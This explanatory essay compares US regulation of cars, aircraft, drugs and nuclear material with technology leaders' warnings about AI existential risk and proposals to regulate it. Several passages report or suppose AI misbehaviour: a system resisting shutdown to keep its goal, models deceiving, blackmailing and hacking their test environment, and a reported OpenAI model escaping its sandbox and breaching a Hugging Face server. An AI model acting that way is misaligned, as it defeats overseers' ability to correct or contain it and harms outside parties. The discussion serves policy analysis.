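# What technology leaders say about AI as an existential risk, and whether AI should be regulated like cars, aircraft and drugs

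## Existential risk, and how cars, aircraft and drugs are regulated

In August 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a founder of OpenAI, wrote that governments regulate whatever is "a danger to the public", naming cars, planes, food and drugs, and that they should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) too. Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, printed the post next to another in which Musk rated AI "vastly more risk than North Korea", whose leader was then threatening a missile strike on Guam. The first post compares rules, while the second compares dangers. A person can believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war without believing that governments should regulate it as they regulate aircraft, or the reverse. A month before these posts, according to Fortune (2017), Musk told US governors that AI threatened civilization in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs did not, which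 hints that rules built for those products might fit AI badly.

Like Musk, the heads of several leading technology companies have warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity or permanently strip it of power. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a regulator modelled on the one for aviation. By the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on how fast or how far AI advances. Critics doubt the danger, the motives of the people who warn of it, or a government agency's ability to do much about it. Following the debate requires a few terms and a fairly exact understanding of what a company must do in the United States before it can sell a car, an airliner or a drug.

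### What the warnings are about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this sense in 2002. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilization recovered. The definition does cover a future in which everybody survived but people never again had any say over what happened to them.

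The warnings mostly concern frontier models. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A system that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary next year, which makes the term awkward to use in law.

Superintelligence means possible future AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building their more capable successors. It ranges from an engineer letting a model write some code for the next model to a hypothetical laboratory where AI systems choose and run the experiments and train the next generation without human help. People who fear superintelligence often fear this process too, because each generation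 could shorten the wait for the next and leave less time to notice mistakes.

The harm could come from misuse or loss of control. In misuse, an AI system helps someone who wants to do damage, such as a terrorist who gets instructions for growing a pathogen or a criminal gang that breaks into a power company. In loss of control, people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A company might get the goal slightly wrong when training a system, then find that the system resists being switched off because that would keep it from achieving the goal. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a thief might steal a model, remove its safeguards and then lose control of it.

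The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters for regulation mainly because of timing. Most misuse starts once outsiders can use a model, so a check before release can catch a good deal of it. Loss of control could start earlier, while the company is still training the system or testing it internally. It therefore matters when the government first gets a say under each existing regime, and for cars that is very late.

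### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the federal safety standards for cars under a 1966 statute. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. The agency published the first of them in February 1967. Standards numbered in the 100s deal with avoiding crashes, those in the 200s with protecting people during a crash, and those in the 300s with what happens afterwards. Individual standards cover lamps, seat belts, and dashboard controls and displays. A 2020 NHTSA notice describes the standards as a threshold, the minimum a vehicle must achieve.

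The United States relies on self-certification, so no official approves the car. The maker declares that its product meets the legal standard, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. The maker must use "reasonable care" in making the declaration, which it prints on a label fixed to the vehicle. NHTSA encourages companies to run the tests that the standards describe and publishes its own laboratory procedures so that they know what to expect. A manufacturer has until 30 days after production begins to tell the agency who it is and what it makes.

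After that, the agency can test vehicles against the standards, which NHTSA said in a letter about seat covers that it does periodically. It can also look for defects, and this power is broader because a product can have a safety defect without breaking any standard. No federal standard applied to the seat covers in that letter, so their seller had nothing to certify. If the covers had turned out to be dangerous, the duty to warn owners and fix the problem would still have applied.

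A defect investigation usually begins with complaints from owners and data that manufacturers must hand over. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens both for patterns. If a pattern looks serious, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for its records. It then either closes the case or moves to an engineering analysis, a longer inquiry in which it may run its own tests. After this analysis, the office can ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the manufacturer's answer in public, and then order the recall.

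A law passed in 2000 requires companies that make or sell 5,000 or more light vehicles a year in the United States to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage and field reports. Smaller manufacturers have to report only claims about deaths. All manufacturers must keep records of possible safety malfunctions for five years and tell the agency when they recall a substantially similar product abroad.

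Manufacturers can also find the fault themselves. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a standard, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. Whoever finds the problem, the manufacturer must notify owners and dealers and provide a remedy, usually free, while NHTSA monitors the campaign. The law bars NHTSA from spending its own money on recalls. A recall seldom takes a car out of use. The company must offer a repair, but the owner still has to bring the car in.

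### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design against set standards before it may enter service, a process called type certification. The FAA also separately approves the factory and each aircraft built there. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases, from the first briefing to the production certificate.

The company starts by briefing the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applying for a type certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager and makes a first assessment of the risks. The agency and the company then settle which rules this particular design has to meet, and the FAA formally establishes those rules as the "certification basis". Car regulation has no real counterpart to this step. If a design has unusual features, the FAA can issue special conditions written for it, grant an exemption, or accept a different safety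 measure that gives an equivalent level of protection. The agency therefore has a procedure for handling new features, though it still needs to know enough about them to write sensible conditions.

Next the company drafts certification plans, which state exactly how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA judges whether those methods are technically sound and sets the criteria for acceptance before the results come in, so neither side can easily change them later.

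The testing phase is the most rigorous. The applicant supplies detailed engineering data and safety assessments, and runs long programmes of ground and flight tests. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and the agency authorizes and oversees the official flight tests. The company must correct any problems the tests reveal. Section 44704 of the U.S. Code requires the head of the FAA to issue a type certificate on finding that the aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly", and meets the regulations and minimum standards. An aircraft that does not meet these conditions cannot be certified.

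Congress allows the FAA to delegate some of this checking, including examination, testing and even issuing certificates, to qualified private persons. A programme called Organization Designation Authorization extends this to whole companies. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7*, part of its manual for type certification, applies to the agency's own offices and to "persons and organizations designated by the Administrator". A manufacturer with an authorization has a unit of its own employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf, under the FAA's supervision. So an engineer may be paid by the company that wants the certificate while deciding, for the government, whether part of the design complies. This arrangement gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, but makes the checking less independent.

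After the FAA certifies a design, the company also needs a production certificate to show that its factory can build the design properly each time. FAA staff audit the factory's quality system, its control of materials and its oversight of suppliers. Under the statute, as reproduced at OpenJurist, the agency issues the certificate when it finds that the duplicates will conform to the approved type. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which verifies that it matches the approved design and is in safe operating condition. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder of a production certificate may obtain airworthiness certificates "without further showing". The agency in effect relies on its audit of the factory instead of repeating the whole inspection for every airliner.

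The FAA can still act after an aircraft enters service. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the agency issues an airworthiness directive to correct an unsafe condition discovered in a type already in service. Operators may fly an affected aircraft only as the directive allows. The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate, and in an emergency it can ground every aircraft of a type at once.

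Crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and the Department of Transportation. Its investigators recover the flight recorders and examine the wreckage and maintenance records to determine the probable cause. The airline and the manufacturer may lend technical staff to help establish the facts, but the board alone decides on the cause. It then publishes a report with recommendations. The board cannot enforce them, write rules or ground aircraft, but the Secretary of Transportation must formally answer its recommendations to the department within 90 days. The board is kept separate because the FAA's approval of an aircraft may be part of the cause of a crash, and the FAA would be a poor judge of its own work.

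### Drugs

The government steps in even earlier for medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval, which means the maker must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Section 355 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. A company deals with the agency years before it has anything to sell, because it needs clearance to run the experiments.

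A new drug is first tested in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic questions about safety, a stage that the FDA's *The Drug Development Process* calls preclinical research. The company then files an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, manufacturing information, any earlier data from people and a detailed plan for each proposed trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a review team has 30 days to let the trials go ahead or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops them. The grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers and too little information about the dangers. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the study.

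Human trials normally run in three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, over several months. Researchers want to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. For a cancer drug they recruit patients with that cancer.
- Phase 2 takes up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts from several months to two years. It yields more data on safety and helps the researchers design the next trial, though it is too small to show whether the drug is beneficial.
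- Phase 3 enrols between 300 and 3,000 patients for one to four years. Researchers try to establish whether the drug benefits a specific population, and because the trials are larger and longer they are likelier to pick up rare or delayed side effects.

Once it has the results, the company submits a new drug application, which must include every study, including unfavourable ones, along with the proposed labelling and directions for use. According to an FDA outline, the agency has 60 days to decide whether the file is fit for review. The review team then has six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians and statisticians review the clinical data, and pharmacologists review the animal studies. Inspectors visit the trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, and others inspect the factory. If a hard question remains, the agency may call in a committee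 of outside experts, which meets with a patient representative and takes public comments. The team makes a recommendation, and a senior official either approves the drug or sends a letter declining to approve the application as it stands.

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), summarizes this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. For decades the FDA usually expected two such trials. Congress has permitted one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and in February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that this would become the default, according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* in the trade publication Clinical Supply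 Leader. In June the agency issued a draft guidance for comment, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is not binding. The company is still responsible for supplying the evidence.

Regulation continues after a drug is approved, partly because nobody can know everything about its safety when it goes on sale, as the FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems, and the agency can add warnings or change the dosage advice. Its inspectors visit factories, sometimes unannounced, and can shut one that falls below minimum standards. The company generally needs fresh approval before it changes the drug's formulation, labelling or dose strength. To develop the drug for a new use, it must return to the investigational stage.

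A manufacturer usually stops selling a drug when the FDA asks it to, according to an archived FDA page, and the agency can take legal action if the manufacturer refuses. The formal process for withdrawing approval gives the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, under the regulation *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the Social Security Administration's copy of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", with the hearing to follow. The Secretary may not delegate that power.

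### Nuclear plants and nuclear material

Nuclear power is regulated more strictly still, because the government controls the activity itself, even when nothing is for sale. Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity without government permission, which can be withdrawn. A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a commercial reactor and to run one, either in two steps or through a combined licence. An operating licence lasts for a fixed term of up to 40 years, after which the owner must apply to renew it. The commission has long stationed inspectors at working plants to watch operations from day to day. Anyone who holds plutonium or enriched uranium also needs a licence, even just to store it, and holders of significant quantities must guard and account for them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United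 Nations, check the declared material of countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no comparable international inspectorate keeps count of cars or medicines.

The phrase "regulated like cars, aircraft and drugs" therefore covers arrangements that disagree about nearly everything a company would care about.

| | What the company must show | To whom | When | Who can withdraw the product |
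|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | That the vehicle meets every applicable safety standard, by its own declaration | Nobody in advance; NHTSA tests vehicles and investigates defects | Declaration before sale, government checks after it | The maker, by recall; NHTSA, by ordering one. The usual result is a repair |
| Aircraft | That the design meets the agreed rules, that the factory can reproduce it, and that each aircraft conforms and is safe to fly | The FAA, partly through designated employees of the manufacturer | Before entry into service, with continuing oversight | The FAA, by directive, by grounding the type, or by suspending or revoking a certificate |
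| Drugs | That human trials carry no unreasonable risk; later, that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | The FDA | Before the first human trial and again before sale, with monitoring afterwards | The maker, voluntarily; the FDA, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing; the Secretary of Health and Human Services, at once in an emergency |
| Nuclear plants and material | That the applicant can build and run the plant safely, or can guard and account for the material | The NRC | Before construction, operation or possession | The NRC, by suspending or revoking the licence |

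## What technology leaders have said about the danger of AI

Cars, aircraft and drugs had all killed people before Congress wrote today's rules for them. The AI catastrophes that technology leaders describe have not happened, so their warnings are predictions, and they differ. Some leaders fear extinction, while others fear a future in which everybody survives but a machine, or a single company, makes the decisions.

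### From "summoning the demon" to North Korea

In August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said that "we are summoning the demon". In the same talk he said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, national or international, but did not say what kind. A few months later he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

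Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit at the end of January 2015, also said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He expected machines to take over a lot of jobs first, which he thought could be good, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern.

A month later Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI that December, published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and, unlike most people who gave early warnings, explained why. He argued that developers usually give a program something to optimize, that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted, and that most goals could be served by resources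 people are using. A capable enough program might therefore wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without wishing them harm. Altman also worried that self-improving software could make progress look slow and then suddenly very fast, though he said the change might be too gradual to notice.

Altman thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen, but he doubted that a virus would kill everybody. People who compare dangers tend not to separate how likely a disaster is from how many people it would kill. When Musk ranked AI above nuclear weapons, he could have meant that an AI catastrophe was more probable, or that fewer people would survive it.

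Musk's comparison of AI with North Korea on 12 August 2017 has the same problem. Segarra reported that Musk posted it with a picture bearing the words "In the end the machines will win". The threatened strike on Guam could have happened that month, but Musk named no event or date for the danger from AI, so nobody can check whether he was right.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, technology leaders soon began issuing warnings together. In March 2023, Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. According to Time magazine, the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign it, and many critics thought a pause was implausible.

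On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, published a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." This time the heads of the leading companies signed, including Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Other signatories included Gates; Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of the startup Inflection AI; Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI.

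Time noted that nobody from Meta was among the signatories, although Meta's AI division was near the front of the field. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed the idea that AI poses an existential risk. His colleagues' absence fits that view, but it does not show that they were asked to sign and refused.

The sentence compares the danger of AI to the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't specify how AI should be regulated. The examples don't settle this, because governments deal with the two in very different ways. Against pandemics they track infections, stockpile vaccines and sometimes close borders. To prevent nuclear war they rely on treaties, inspections and the threat of retaliation. A signatory could have wanted an agency like the FAA, an international treaty, more money for research, or voluntary promises from the companies, since all of these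 would count as "mitigating" the risk.

So many people could sign probably because the statement made no concrete proposal. The organizers wanted to open up discussion and show the public how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a concrete proposal would have lost them signatures, as it had in March. Signatories who had proposals published them elsewhere. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues posted an essay on governing superintelligence that same month. Altman believed in the danger and was calling for global regulation, but he also objected to parts of the European Union's draft AI law.

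The statement is therefore good evidence that the heads of three leading AI companies were willing in 2023 to warn in writing about the risk of extinction from AI. It doesn't show that they agreed on regulating AI like cars, planes, food and drugs, a comparison Musk made in 2017.

### The warnings of 2026

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words and the longest account of the danger by any head of an AI company. He wrote that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but that many American policymakers had stopped listening. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced the essay as a warning to the world, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies.

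Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country in about 2027 and think ten times as fast as everybody else. He suggests that a competent official would call this the most serious national security threat in a century. The country might have hostile intentions. If it obeyed orders instead, terrorists could use some of its inhabitants, or a dictator or a rogue company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands, and the speed of change might be destabilizing in ways nobody has thought of. The economic harms could be terrible without being existential, so Amodei's warning covers more than extinction.

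Amodei also disagrees with the older argument for expecting disaster. Altman reasoned in 2015 that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to take resources or preserve itself. Pessimists go further and claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, an argument Amodei traces back at least 20 years. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on.

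Developers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking the software around them, and they often cannot predict what a model will do. As models improve, they can also stick to a course of action for longer. Amodei thinks some of the strange behaviour will be both persistent and destructive, and his argument does not depend on a particular cause. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it was in a video game and had to defeat all the other players. He calls this "a real risk with a measurable probability", but does not give a figure there.

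Amodei's version is the more persuasive of the two because part of it rests on what developers have observed. The step from a model that cheats on a test to one that threatens humanity is still a forecast. Amodei acknowledges that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the dangers may never materialize. If people act decisively and carefully, he writes, "our odds are good".

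Musk sounded far more relaxed, and also more fatalistic, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), published on 23 July. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he thought it unlikely. He said the gap between AI and people would be greater than the one between people and chimpanzees, and "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge".

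Years earlier Musk had used much the same comparison as a warning, pointing out that humans had pushed the other apes into a very small habitat. Now he expected "amazing abundance" as the most likely outcome and had decided to "look on the bright side". He saw no way to stop AI, and thought people probably shouldn't stop it even if they could. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he can still go from "exhilaration to terror" about AI within a day.

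A permanent loss of human control could meet the definition of existential risk even if the machines kept everyone fed. Musk seems to think such a loss is compatible with a good future, provided that the AI cares about people, but Amodei and Altman do not. Leaders who agree that humans may soon lose control can therefore disagree about whether that would be a disaster.

At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, Altman said that "the world is right to be afraid of this", a remark that has since spread in shortened form. *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by "this" he meant that a few AI companies might gain too much power, exert undue influence on the economy and push a worldview on people. He was not talking about extinction in that sentence. The headline of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (Moore,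 2026) also tied the fear to AI's influence.

Altman did raise loss of control, as a separate danger. In 2015 he had based his argument on what a future machine might do, but in the same 2026 conversation he described an accident at OpenAI. He said that an older model, during testing, broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called this the worst accident OpenAI had seen.

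*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Altman named the same two dangers a few days before the conference. Humans might lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable", or AI might give one person, company or country enormous power. He wrote that avoiding both would require a "narrow middle path". The path is narrow partly because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. If a government allowed only one closely guarded laboratory to build the strongest systems, it might reduce the chance of humans losing control of AI but give that laboratory the power Altman worries about.

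He repeated the warning on a podcast that autumn. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* (2026) quotes him as saying that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems, "and we can't get it back". This is a warning of existential risk because he describes the loss of control as permanent.

The heads of the larger technology companies have used less vivid language. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible, but would not put a number on it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, had told Fridman a month earlier that the underlying risk was pretty high, but that he was optimistic because people would rise to meet it. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Microsoft to lead its consumer AI business, said in December 2025 that the company would stop developing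 any system that might run away from it. All three take the danger seriously in these remarks, but Pichai's optimism depends on people noticing the danger in time and cooperating.

### The probabilities leaders have given

Some leaders have estimated the probability of doom from AI, which people in the field call "p(doom)". Musk said in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). The table also lists figures from Amodei, from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and from Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

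| Who and when | Probability | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | None given |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None given |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
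| Musk, 2025, as Minton Beddoes recalled it | 10% to 20% | Killer robots wipe out humanity | Ten years, as she took it |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

The apparent agreement between these figures is mostly an illusion. Hinton and Musk both chose 10% to 20%, but Hinton was talking about extinction within three decades, while Musk was talking about AI "go[ing] bad", which could happen in many ways that left most people alive. The time span matters just as much. If the annual risk were constant, a 20% chance over ten years would mean about 2.2% a year, but over thirty years only about 0.7%.

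Some estimates are also conditional on human-level AI arriving. Someone might think that it has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everybody. That person could truthfully answer 20% if the question assumed that human-level AI would arrive, or 10% if it didn't. Legg's estimate was conditional in this way, and so was the median estimate of 5% when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers.

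A leader's estimate may also depend on what they expect other people to do. The good odds Amodei gave in 2026 assume decisive and careful action. A leader who expects governments to step in may give a lower risk estimate than one who expects them to do nothing, even if they agree completely about the technology. None of the people in the table supplied a calculation that would let a reader separate their views of the technology from their expectations about how others will act.

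Numbers also change as other people repeat them. In July 2026 Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice about his earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% risk. He first answered that the risk was "not zero", then talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. The website CEOInterviews.AI states in its summary of the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that he "maintained" the old figure, but he gives no figure in the site's own transcript.

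These estimates show that several people who know the technology well consider the chance far too high to ignore, but it would be a mistake to average them or treat the latest one as a measurement. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, "but let's say you can't do anything about it." The argument over regulation is about whether anyone can do something about the danger from AI.

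### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Many critics object to the attention these warnings get, however likely extinction is. AI systems already reproduce social biases, spread misinformation and help people make fake pornography of real women, and the critics think talk of extinction distracts from these harms. In a 2023 editorial, which the article *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A commentator in the science magazine Undark added that the people building AI sacrifice much less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with immediate harms and costs. This is partly a criticism of the builders' motives, and it could be true even if the warnings did not distract the public.

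When the 2023 statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks important risks, and thought it reckless to attend only to present risks or only to future ones. Two political scientists in Zurich tested whether people actually care about both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result afterwards.

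Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

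People who read the existential headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

If the warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the same readers should have become less worried about those harms, and the changes in the next table should be negative. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

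| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

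Six of the seven changes are positive, including the only statistically significant one, which is evidence against distraction. The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. This seems right, although a small effect on how much people think present harms matter remains possible.

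Participants in every group of the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, including those who had read five headlines about the end of the world. Hoes was fairly careful about the result in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments test only part of the objection. The participants came from an online panel and answered after reading a few headlines, whereas the public has had years of warnings from famous people. More importantly, a survey respondent can worry about two things without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. By late 2023 existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. A critic who thinks it displaced other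 business there would need evidence from agendas and budgets, which these experiments could not provide.

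## The case for regulating AI like cars, aircraft and drugs

In 2017 Musk thought governments could do a good deal about the danger from AI with methods they already had. He made this case across a speech to US governors on 15 July and Twitter posts on 12 August and 26 November. He later came to prefer having AI companies review one another's models, but Altman and Amodei have used the comparison with other industries to propose a licensing agency, compulsory tests and a way of learning from accidents.

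### Musk's argument in 2017

The post of 12 August that Segarra printed contains a whole argument in two sentences. With the steps separated, it runs:

1. Governments regulate everything that is a danger to the public, including cars, planes, food and drugs.
2. AI is a danger to the public.
3. Governments should therefore regulate AI.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the argument starts from what governments do and ends with what they ought to do. Somebody who thought aircraft regulation was a waste of money could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. Musk had addressed this problem in his July speech. In The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, he asks whether people would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to skimp on safety after a bad quarter. He thought even extreme libertarians would want somebody to keep an eye on the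 aircraft companies. He also admitted that, as the head of a regulated car company and a regulated rocket company, he found regulation "pretty irksome". He stated the missing premise directly on 26 November, when he said that "public risks require public oversight", as CNBC reported.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said he was optimistic about AI and called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". But Musk's August argument does not depend on a doomsday scenario, since a chatbot that gave people lethal medical advice would also be a danger to the public. This makes the argument easy to accept but its conclusion weak. Musk named both the car and drug industries without choosing between them. Regulating AI like cars would mean letting companies certify their own models and recalling the bad ones, while regulating it like drugs would mean making companies prove that a model was safe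 before selling it.

Musk's July speech added an argument about timing, which does depend on the danger being extreme. He told the governors that regulation normally starts after a lot of bad things have happened and the public has protested. Companies resist, and an agency appears years later. He thought this delay had been bad but bearable in the past, because none of those disasters threatened civilization. He said that with AI, "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late."

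Musk also based an argument for regulation on competition. In his view, a company that believes its rival is racing to build AI has to race as well, or the rival will crush it. If its managers slow down to check for dangers, shareholders will ask why the competitor is moving faster. Musk wanted regulators to tell all the companies at once to pause and make sure their systems were safe, and to let them continue once the regulators were convinced. This may be his best argument, because it explains why well-meaning companies might fail to act alone and doesn't depend on comparing AI to other industries. But it requires the regulator to reach every serious competitor, including those abroad.

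### If AI is more dangerous than a plane crash

In July Musk contrasted AI with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which he said hurt individuals but not society as a whole. Four months later he used the same four industries as a model for governing AI, writing that governments had to regulate it "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars".

The statements are compatible. If people accept government oversight of a machine that can kill 300 passengers, they have more reason to accept it for one that might kill everybody. But this doesn't show that both need the same kind of oversight, and the difference in danger is a reason to doubt that they do.

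Car, aircraft and drug regulators learn from failure, since recalls, airworthiness directives and new drug warnings mostly respond to problems in products already in use. These systems can improve after each accident because nearly all of the population is still alive, and Musk's point was that this might not be true after an AI disaster.

Musk could reply that aircraft certification and drug approval come before the harm, and that governments should copy those parts. That is fair, but an FDA reviewer knows what to look for partly because earlier drugs injured people. A new AI regulator would have far fewer cases to learn from, and if Musk is right, it could not safely wait to learn from a catastrophe.

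How much this matters depends on whether AI failures vary in severity. If models capable of terrible damage usually have predecessors that did minor damage in a similar way, regulators can learn from the minor cases. Amodei leaned towards this view when he told the Senate in 2023 that it might be best to approach the long-term risks indirectly, by dealing with more imminent risks that "serve as practice for them". But regulators couldn't learn this way from a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. So the comparison with aircraft works better for misuse and small losses of control than for the extinction scenario that worried Musk.

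Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, and he was surprised that Musk wanted rules for AI before anybody knew exactly what they were dealing with. He said that if someone proposed a colourless, odourless and explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and there would be no natural gas. He asked what a government could do besides telling companies to slow down.

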